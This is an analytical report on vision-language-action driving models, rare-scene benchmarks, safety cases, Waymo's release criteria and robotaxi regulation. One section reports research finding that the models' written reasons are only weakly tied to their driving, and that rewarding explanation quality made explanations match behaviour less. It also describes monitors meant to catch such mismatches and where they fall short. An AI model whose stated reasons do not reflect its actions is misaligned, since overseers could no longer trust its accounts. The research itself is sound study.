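2. Cosmos-Reason, a language and image model, processes these tokens together with the car's recent motion. NVIDIA had trained it on 3.7 million questions about images, partly to teach it how physical things behave.
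3. The model generates a short reason of about 40 tokens, such as that the car is slowing for a pedestrian in the crosswalk. In the training examples, the decision comes from a fixed list of manoeuvres, and its cause must appear in the footage before the decision.
4. A smaller network, called the action expert, starts with random numbers and refines them in five steps into 64 pairs of values. Each pair gives the acceleration and the curvature of the path for a tenth of a second.
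5. Equations of motion convert the pairs into a path for the next 6.4 seconds, which conventional control software follows.

NVIDIA trained the model on driving data from 25 countries, including 700,000 video segments labelled with reasons. The company then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs.

Alpamayo-R1's whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor, just under the usual limit of 100. Generating the reason takes 70 of those milliseconds. At 65 mph, a car travels 2.9 metres in 99 milliseconds, but only 0.8 metres if the model skips the reason. A more thorough reason of 400 tokens would take 0.7 seconds, during which the car would travel about 20 metres. In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained eight models to give shorter reasons tied to visible objects, which saved an average of 0.32 seconds per frame.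 That saving is more than three times Alpamayo-R1's total delay, so many research models are still far too slow for a moving car.

NVIDIA released the newest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, in August 2026, according to the company's *LLM Info*. The model has 34 billion parameters, which alone take up 68 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. NVIDIA suggests using it outside the car to teach smaller models that can run on a vehicle's computer, so testing the large model does not test the one that would drive.

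Few VLA models carry public passengers so far. NVIDIA says Alpamayo-R1 drove a test vehicle through city streets without human intervention, but gives no mileage. Mercedes and NVIDIA already have a driver-assistance system for city trips, and in October they agreed to work towards level 4 cars that use Alpamayo software (Zurvas, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*). *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* (Potter) lists six companies building on NVIDIA's hardware, though some may use their own driving software. None of these projects was a full commercial service in late October. Waymo uses a component trained with Gemini in its public service, but mainly to give hints to faster software.

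### Scores on rare scenes

WOD-E2E, Waymo's public dataset for testing end-to-end driving, contains 4,021 segments of rare scenes. In a trial of its selection method, Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of driving, and automatic filters kept 0.1 percent. Human reviewers then kept about 30 percent of that, leaving roughly one mile in 3,000.

The categories include road closures for construction, uniformed people directing traffic, and flooded roads. So by October 2025, Waymo had identified all three as rare scenes worth testing, but its cars still made errors in each of them in 2026. Including a scene in a test set does not guarantee that the software in service handles it. The published scores come from research models, not from Waymo's driving software.

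For each scene, raters score three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. They deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model gets a rated path's full score if its own path is close enough after three and five seconds. Outside that tolerance, the score falls quickly:

score = rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the distance from the rated path divided by the allowed distance, using the larger of the sideways and lengthwise figures. At 25 mph or more, the sideways tolerance at three seconds is 1 metre. A model that is 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 at that moment scores 6.3 for it. If the model is within the tolerance at five seconds, it scores 10 then and about 8.2 overall.

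This method sensibly allows for several good answers, but it is lenient about some basic errors. The lengthwise tolerance at the same speed is 7.2 metres after five seconds, so a car could end up well past where it should have stopped, perhaps beside a school bus's stop arm, and still get full marks. The final score also can't fall below 4, even if the car turns right where every rated path turns left.

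By October 2025, the best model with a published description was Poutine, a VLA model with a score of 7.99. Two other VLA models scored 7.74 and 7.56. UniPlan and a lightweight network, neither of which has a language model, scored 7.78 and 7.54. A language model can help, but these results don't show that a driving system needs one.

NVIDIA's tests include newer models:

| Test | Alpamayo 2 Super | Alpamayo 1.5 | Best other model listed |
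|---|---|---|---|
| Average path error on 1,434 hard samples, best of six attempts | 0.911 m | 0.916 m | None |
| Simulation score in 913 rebuilt scenes (higher is better) | 1.50 ± 0.13 | 1.37 ± 0.10 | None |
| Reasoning about driving scenes | 0.433 | 0.414 | GPT-5.5: 0.502 |
| LingoQA, questions about driving videos | 79.2 | 74.2 | Qwen3-VL 32B: 72.2 |

More than tripling the model's size reduced its path error by only half a percent. That error is measured on the best of six attempts, but a car can drive only one path. The simulation score improved more, though by little more than the margin of error. If the score is still defined as it was in 2025, the model drove about 1.5 km between incidents in which it left the road or came too close to another road user. That distance doesn't predict ordinary driving, because these scenes are hard, but it is far short of what a robotaxi needs. GPT-5.5,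 a general-purpose model, did better at reasoning about the scenes, but answering questions about a scene well doesn't prove that a model can drive through it.

### Whether the answers depend on the picture

A model can answer many driving questions correctly without using the picture. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers. Testers ask the questions in 17 settings, which include clear pictures, corrupted pictures and text alone. If a model scores as well without the picture as with it, the score is not evidence that it understood the scene.

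*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) cites an extreme case from DriveBench in which "Going Straight" is the right answer to about 78.6 percent of one set of multiple-choice questions about what a vehicle is doing. A model can get that score by always giving that answer. According to *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), DriveBench's main finding is that models depend considerably on language patterns when the picture is poor. The 2026 paper also describes a later benchmark, USB, which applies 20 kinds of disturbance to less orderly driving scenes and grades both the decision and the reasoning.

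*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which objects in a scene matter. For example, a green light is the reason the car may go. A pedestrian at the kerb doesn't affect the car yet but would by stepping out, and a parked van makes no difference. The best of 13 models, a general model called Cosmos-Reason 2, answered 70.6 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 45.8 percent for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA built from Cosmos-Reason 2, got only 36.9 percent.

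Training for driving may have damaged the model's general knowledge, and Chembu and colleagues blame the rewards used in that training. But they also counted answers in the wrong format as errors. A score below chance suggests that formatting errors or a fixed habit of answering explains part of the drop.

There was also almost no correlation between a model's answers and the accuracy of its paths (r = −0.1). With only 13 models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible. When asked to plan as if the scene were different, most models swerved wildly, stopped by default or kept to their original path. That test described the change in words without altering the pictures, so a model that fails to stop for a red light described in text might still stop for a real one.

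### Whether the stated reason causes the action

When a vision-language-action (VLA) model gives a pedestrian as its reason for slowing, the pedestrian may have caused the braking, or the model may have generated a plausible sentence alongside a path it would have produced anyway. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stated reason affects the path. They kept the images the same and changed the reason inside four models, including Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, for example by replacing a reason to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the road was clear. To separate the effect of meaning from that of wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the original meaning.

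Reversing the meaning of the stated reason changed the car's path much less than blanking the cameras did. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so even a much smaller effect could matter on the road. But changing "stop" to "the road is clear" should also have a large effect if the text controls the car. The researchers then erased the object named in the reason from the pictures and ran the models again. They conclude from both experiments that the stated reasons are only weakly tied to the driving.

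Alpamayo-R1's action expert, the part that plans the car's path, receives the processed images and the car's motion as well as the model's written reason, so it can plan a path without relying on the text. In a small probe by Chembu and colleagues, giving Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons did not change its path at all, though they tried this on only one scene.

Reasoning can still improve driving. On difficult scenes, Alpamayo-R1's path error was about 12 percent lower than that of a version trained only on paths. A version that predicted simple manoeuvre labels instead of reasons achieved roughly half of that improvement. *GRAVA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tied each reason to particular objects and positions, and its model's driving score in simulation was 20.5 percent higher than that of a model that gave no reasons. The benchmark is internal, so outsiders can't repeat the test. These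 gains are consistent with the editing experiments, because learning to give reasons may improve a model's internal processing even if the final text has little effect.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. In their human evaluation, better reasoning did not consistently accompany better paths. Gammelli and Pavone also trained a model to be more faithful, but the improvement over the best existing method was only 4 percent.

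Rewarding a driving model for good explanations can make them match its driving less closely. When NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 only for the quality of its explanations, their grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but their agreement with the car's path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85. This is useful, but the model could produce a matching explanation and path from the same images without one causing the other.

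*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check, while the car is driving, whether its actions match its stated reasons. The paper's 150 examples from Alpamayo 1.5 include no case of pulling over, because the model rarely or never outputs that decision, which is a serious gap for level 4 driving. Such monitors also can't detect an error when the stated reason is wrong but the car's actions match it.

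### Feeding failures back into training

Training directly on disengagements works poorly. The mistake often happens before the driver takes over, one recording is very little data, and some drivers take over for no good reason. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, developed a method to deal with all three problems, using cases from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou:

1. A prediction model learns how other road users moved in the driving software's earlier training.
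2. For each road user in the recording, it generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01 percent, the method marks that movement as unfamiliar.
3. The first unfamiliar movement becomes the starting point of the problem. If there is none, the method discards the case.
4. A simulator rebuilds the scene. In some runs the unfamiliar movement happens exactly as recorded, and in others the road user reacts to the car, which adds variety.
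5. The software practises in these scenes, with rewards for progress and a penalty for collisions.

The team tried this on 100 cases of a cyclist or pedestrian rushing across the road and 100 of a vehicle cutting in. It trained on fewer than five cases of each type and tested on all of them in simulation. The remaining runs after collisions and passes are those in which the car got stuck:

| Training method | Rushing across: collided / stuck / passed | Cutting in: collided / stuck / passed |
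|---|---|---|
| Plain replay of the recording | 45% / 0% / 55% | 42% / 0% / 58% |
| Same method, random starting point | 12% / 39% / 49% | 35% / 15% / 50% |
| DRARL | 0% / 18% / 82% | 6% / 13% / 81% |

Finding the right starting point clearly mattered. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method avoids excessive caution, but the car got stuck in 18 percent of the crossing cases and never got stuck after plain replay. On a real street, the method would have turned some collisions into blocked lanes.

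The method also misses many of the errors in this report because it detects only road users that move unexpectedly. Cones, floodwater and a waiting school bus do not move. If a safety driver took over because the car was entering a closed lane, the method would probably flag nothing as unfamiliar and discard the case. A developer who relied on it alone would keep the near-collisions but lose much of the evidence about misunderstood scenes.

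Retraining can also affect behaviour in scenes that developers never meant to change, because the same network handles all of them. Hand-designed priorities can interact too, as they did around school buses in Waymo's August 2025 release. Developers therefore rerun old tests after every change. Zhou and colleagues, for example, included pedestrians who speed up slightly but don't rush out, to check whether the car had become too cautious.

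Checking whether retraining on a rare scene has caused failures elsewhere takes a great many ordinary scenes. Suppose retraining cuts the failure rate from 50 to 5 percent in a scene that a car meets once every 100,000 miles. This prevents 0.45 failures over that distance. The car may also pass a pedestrian waiting at a kerb every 10 miles, or 10,000 times over the same distance. One extra failure in every 22,000 of those encounters would cancel the benefit, if the failures are equally serious. Ruling out a failure rate that high takes about 67,000 runs without a failure, by the rule of three. At five minutes each, those runs would take almost eight months of driving day and night on a test track, so developers have to look for most side effects in simulation.

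## How to build and check a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It states what crash rates, encounter counts and simulator scores are supposed to prove, and they are only useful for approving a driverless car once that is stated.

### Claim, argument, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a broad claim, for example that a robotaxi is safe enough to carry passengers on the surface streets of one city. In the argument, the developer splits this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test, then supports those with evidence. Anything the developer relies on without testing is an assumption.

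For school buses, the claim might be that the car never passes a stopped bus while the bus's signals are on. The argument would be that the car detects the signals, waits until they go off, and refers uncertain cases to a remote worker. Recorded encounters could support the first two steps, and tests of the remote staff could support the third. The case would also assume that no other goal takes priority over waiting and that the remote worker answers correctly.

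Both assumptions failed in Waymo's cars, the first after the August 2025 release and the second in Austin on 12 January 2026. Anyone checking a safety case should therefore look at the assumptions first. A good case lists the known reasons to doubt its claims, which engineers call defeaters, and answers them.

### What the standards ask of a learned system

Four standards matter most here. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarizes three of them, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the newest, ISO/PAS 8800.

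| Standard | What it covers | An error it would apply to |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | Pony.ai's software shutting down just before a crash |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough | A Waymo detecting floodwater, slowing down and driving in |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | A perception system failing to detect people in bright yellow clothing |
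| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole product | All of these |

Nothing seems to have broken in most of the elementary errors in the public record, so ISO 21448 applies to them. The standard requires developers to look for conditions that make a working system behave badly, such as an unusual arrangement of cones.

UL 4600 requires an evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe, even when something fails. It does not prescribe how to achieve that safety. A company that follows the standard has therefore organized its reasoning well, but it has not necessarily met any particular error rate.

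ISO/PAS 8800 focuses less on the code than on the data and tools used to train and test the software. For lane closures, a developer would have to show that the training data include closures at night, in rain, and with barrels instead of cones. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticizes the standard for assuming that somebody has already translated the risk target for the whole vehicle into targets for its AI components. It argues that nobody has done this for level 3 systems.

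It is hard to predict how often a car will fail from how often its perception network makes errors, because errors can share a cause. Suppose the safety target allows a car to enter at most 1 in 10,000 closed lanes, each closure has 20 cones, and the network misses one cone in ten. If the misses are independent, the car will practically never miss all 20. But if low sun makes the network miss every cone at 1 closure in 1,000, the car could enter ten times as many closed lanes as the target allows. The network's average error rate per cone would be almost the same in both cases.

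A component's test results have to be interpreted in the context of the rest of the car. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) makes this point about AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments for machine-learned components.

### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Industry standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo applies this definition when it decides whether to release new software. They list twelve criteria, and six of these bear directly on elementary errors:

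| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Related error |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the road | Violations per mile or successes per encounter, for the rules it gives priority | Passing school buses |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that need retrieval | The San Francisco power cut |
| Collision avoidance | Simulated conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model driver | The Santa Monica crash |
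| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers and earlier releases | Any new kind of collision |
| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up | Entering a construction zone at speed |
| Field safety | New risks in service, with the option of suspending it | Repeated closed-lane entries |

The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, testing written requirements, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, handling bugs, and tracking unresolved risks.

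Each criterion has an owner, who writes a report on the new release. A committee of senior staff then makes a recommendation, and Waymo's safety board decides. The board can also approve a release with limits. It can exclude dense fog, cap the fleet's mileage, give some cities less of that mileage than others, or install the software on a few cars first.

Such limits are useful, but a gradual rollout catches only the errors that someone is tracking. Waymo had already deployed its August 2025 release broadly when it detected the first known school bus error from that release. Either the early rollout included too few bus encounters or Waymo wasn't checking them closely enough.

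The school bus error also shows why the criteria need to be checked together. A car that moves to avoid blocking others does better on impeded progress, but if it passes a stopped school bus, it does worse on the rules of the road. Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion dominates the others and that Waymo uses judgment to combine them. They add that a single event has blocked or restricted a deployment in the past, so a good average does not automatically outweigh a bad incident.

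Outsiders can't check how strict this process is, because the paper contains no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree first on the measures and then on minimum values. That is a reasonable order for a common standard, but Waymo could publish its own target for school buses without waiting for an agreement.

At Waymo, a separate team of safety experts writes the safety case, the owners of the criteria correct it, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This is better than letting engineers review their own work, but all of these people work for Waymo.

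Koopman calls the school bus violations "a collapse of Waymo's safety argument". The charge is serious because Waymo's safety case is mainly about its process. Favarò and colleagues write that the safety case supports the conclusion that following this process will keep every release free of unreasonable risk. The August 2025 release calls that conclusion into question, but one bad release in several years is still compatible with a process that usually works and corrects its mistakes quickly. The return of the closed-lane errors after the June 2026 remedy is more damaging because it also undermines the claim that mistakes are corrected quickly.

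### Two tests of "safe enough"

One test is whether a fleet causes less harm overall than human drivers would. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this positive risk balance and notes that people usually state it in terms of deaths. It recommends also counting injuries, using figures for the roads where the cars actually drive, and checking whether pedestrians or cyclists bear more of the risk.

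The other test is whether the fleet poses an unreasonable risk in any particular situation. One version is Koopman's standard for school buses, the careful and competent driver.

A fleet can pass the first test and fail the second. In this made-up example, human drivers and a robotaxi fleet each drive 100 million miles and encounter a closed lane every 1,000 miles. One in 50 entries into a closed lane injures somebody.

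| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes outside closed lanes | 400 | 72 |
| Closed lanes met | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Closed lanes entered | 10 | 200 |
| Injury crashes in closed lanes | 0.2 | 4 |
| All injury crashes | 400.2 | 76 |

The robotaxis have 81 percent fewer injury crashes overall but 20 times as many in closed lanes. If they never entered a closed lane, the overall reduction would be 82 percent, so the problem is hard to see in the overall figure.

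The best argument for the overall test is that the robotaxis prevent 324 injury crashes. Banning them because of four crashes in closed lanes would injure far more people than it would protect. The overall test is also much easier to apply, since testing each situation separately can take thousands of encounters. And if we divided driving into 1,000 situations, any fleet would do worse than human drivers in some of them, if only by chance.

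Koopman addresses that last problem by limiting the second test to clear-cut situations that a reasonable driver would easily control. A stopped school bus qualifies, and so do most closed lanes.

The main argument for the second test is that cars can be safer on average while putting some people at greater risk. In the example, passengers and other drivers become much safer while road workers face 20 times the risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which Koopman co-wrote, lists this kind of risk transfer and negligence among the reasons why being safer than a human driver on average isn't enough. A court deciding whether a car was negligent to enter a construction zone won't accept the fleet's average safety as an answer.

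Koopman proposes removing the mishandled situation from the operational design domain until the developer has fixed it, which keeps most of the overall benefit. But in the example, if human drivers take over the excluded trips, each million miles moved to them adds about 3.3 injury crashes outside closed lanes. Keeping the robotaxis away from every closed lane prevents about 3.8 in total, so the exclusion reduces injuries only if it moves less than about 1.2 percent of the miles to human drivers. If the robotaxis can take another street, the exclusion adds a few minutes per trip.

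Waymo accepts the second test, and Favarò and colleagues say both are necessary. The disagreement is about what a company should do when it passes one and fails the other. When criticized for the school bus violations, Waymo cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries. That rate is a good reason to let the cars drive in Austin, but it doesn't show that they should drive near stopped school buses. It is sensible to use the overall test to decide whether a fleet may operate, and the second test to decide where and when.

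### A small safety case for lane closures

A safety case for one behaviour can be short. This example uses an invented target, because there seem to be no public figures on how often human drivers or robotaxis enter a closed lane when they come to one.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Use | Driverless trips on streets and freeways in one metropolitan area |
| Hazard | The car enters a closed lane and hits a worker, a machine or an open trench |
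| Required behaviour | Leave the lane before the closure and never drive between the cones. If already inside, slow down, stop clear of people and call for help |
| Claim | The car enters fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the closed lanes it meets |
| Argument | Advance notice keeps the car away from planned closures. Perception catches the rest, and the planner ranks staying out above an easy merge |
| Assumptions | Road authorities report closures on time, crews place the cones correctly, and remote workers don't direct the car inside |

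The developer should start with the simulated and staged tests described earlier. These tests are good for finding faults, but they cannot establish how often the car will fail on real streets.

By the encounter formula, the cars must encounter about 30,000 closures without entering one to support the claim with 95 percent confidence. At one closure every 1,000 miles, that takes 30 million miles, or about nine years at the pace of Waymo's 2025 California testing. No developer will wait that long, so the evidence has to come in stages. With safety drivers, 3,000 encounters without an entry, over about 3 million miles, would show an entry rate below 1 in 1,000. The developer could then begin driverless trips on slower streets and add freeways as the count grows.

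The encounters also have to involve different closures. If 100 cars pass each closure, 30,000 encounters cover only 300 arrangements of cones. A record with no failures would then show only that the software mishandles fewer than about 1 in 100 arrangements, and one such arrangement could cause a whole line of cars to fail.

A car that fails to recognize a road closure won't record that it entered one, so monitoring needs a source of information other than the car. The developer could compare the cars' routes with the road authority's list of closures, search recordings with slower, more accurate software, and give road crews a phone number to call. Comparing routes with the list would also show how many closures the cars encountered.

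Finally, the case needs a threshold for stopping, chosen before anything goes wrong. Suppose the fleet meets 10,000 closures a month, so the claim allows about one entry. A reasonable rule would be:

- After one entry, the company closes that stretch of road to every car within minutes.
- After four entries in 30 days, or one that injures somebody, it stops all driverless trips on that type of road.

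If the claim is true and the entries are independent, there is about a 2 percent chance of four or more entries in a month. If the real rate is ten times higher, the chance of that is 99 percent. Entries often come in clusters, which would trigger the rule more often, but several cars entering one closure is a good reason to stop anyway.

Waymo's second freeway recall lists eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026. At least four of them must have fallen within 30 days of each other, however they were spread over those 37 days. Under this rule, Waymo would have stopped driverless freeway trips by 6 November at the latest, before three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. A fleet that met many more closures would need a higher threshold.

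### Checking a fix

After a fix, the first thing to check is the number of errors per encounter. Counting errors per week can be very misleading, as two possible results of the same fix show:

| | Before the fix | After, with cars kept away from closures | After, with normal routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closures met | 20,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Closed lanes entered | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Rate | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 10,000 |

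Entries fall by 75 percent in both cases, but in the first the software is no better at handling closures. Even the second isn't conclusive evidence that the fix worked. If the fix did nothing, each of the ten entries would be equally likely to come before or after it, and there would be a 5.5 percent chance of two or fewer coming after. With eight entries before the fix and only one after, the corresponding chance would be 2 percent.

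Companies tend to fix things after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably look better even without a fix. The "before" period should therefore include the quiet months as well. The company should also decide in advance how many encounters it will count after the fix, so that it can't stop counting after a good week.

The next step is to look for side effects. A fix that makes the car more cautious around cones may also make it brake for a stack of them on the pavement, merge too sharply in front of a truck, or wait for remote help while traffic builds up behind. The developer should count these per encounter too, before and after the fix. Waymo's criteria already require it to compare each release's predicted collisions with those of earlier releases. It would also be useful to list a fix's likely side effects before testing it.

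Someone other than the developer should then verify the result. The verifier should choose the test scenes, keep some of them secret, and receive the logs directly. Koopman thinks school districts are right to want to witness the validation of Waymo's next school bus fix. Austin's district was a good verifier partly because it owned the cameras. A road authority could likewise film a few hundred lane closures and count how many robotaxis pass correctly.

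### How governments decide at the end of 2026

None of the five systems below appears to set a maximum error rate for a situation such as a lane closure or a stopped school bus.

| Authority | Decision before service | Control afterwards | Evidence about elementary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | None on driving ability; manufacturers certify their own vehicles | Investigations and recalls | Only after a suspected defect |
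| California | Permits for testing and deployment | Restrictions, suspension or loss of the permit | Companies certify that the cars can obey traffic law; more evidence after a problem |
| United Kingdom | Authorisation and licensing, once the detailed rules exist | Regulation of cars in use | Probably, through the standard of a careful and competent driver |
| UN regulation | Approval after review of a safety case | Monitoring and reports by the manufacturer | Yes, on compliance with traffic rules, but with no fixed pass mark |
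| China | Local permits now; a national standard from July 2027 | Not yet clear under the new standard | Yes, through standard test scenarios, though their coverage of these errors is unclear |

In the United States, federal vehicle standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of them apply to unusual designs, including vehicles with automated driving systems. NHTSA can also grant exemptions, and *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026), from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, lists one for Zoox. Neither the review nor an exemption tests whether a car can drive. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), and none seems to have taken effect since. A recall can force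 a company to correct an elementary error only after its cars have made it.

According to the state's utilities commission (CPUC, 2026), California's DMV issues a deployment permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and a company must get approval before it expands to new areas. Since April 2026, an ordinary car must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before the company can test or deploy it without one, according to the California State Assembly. At the encounter rates assumed earlier, the car would meet about 50 lane closures and five stopped school buses over that distance. Even a perfect record would show only that the car enters fewer than about 1 in 17 closed lanes, and would provide almost no evidence about how it handles school buses.

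California's powers after an error are stronger. The DMV used to be able only to suspend or revoke a permit, or ask for voluntary limits. It can now reduce the fleet, exclude certain roads or weather, shorten the hours, or require a person in the car, as it did when it banned driverless Waymos from freeways. To get a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has corrected the problem. The DMV could then demand error rates per encounter from before and after the fix. A police notice of noncompliance is weaker, because the rules set no penalty for it.

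The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter comparison than Waymo's human benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. The standard can't be applied in full yet. The government still has to develop secondary legislation and guidance on authorisation, operator licensing and the monitoring of cars in use, according to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026).

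On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted two closely matched texts. One is a regulation that binds the countries applying it, such as EU members and Japan. The other is a global technical regulation that the United States, China and Canada can use as a template. The binding text is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object by then.

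Both texts require a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that the system follows traffic rules, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also monitor the cars in service and report safety problems. In countries that apply the binding regulation, a government authority reviews the case independently of the manufacturer.

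How much evidence a safety case provides about elementary errors will depend on the authority that reviews it. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass marks. Its *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it defines a competent and careful driver, and no method would count as better by default. One manufacturer could present an average crash rate while another presented results for each situation. An authority that wants results for each situation will have to ask for them.

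American companies may face the same questions later. After a vote for a global technical regulation, each country is expected to start adopting all or part of it into national law, or to explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

**China** is building on the UN text and adding detail. Its mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under the standard, if the person in a level 3 car fails to take over, the system must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

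*Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the Chinese standard also introduces standardized test scenarios. Fixed scenarios make it easy to compare manufacturers, which a safety case does not. But developers can train for scenarios they know in advance. An authority could reduce that problem by publishing the type of test, such as a lane closed by cones, and changing the layout each time.
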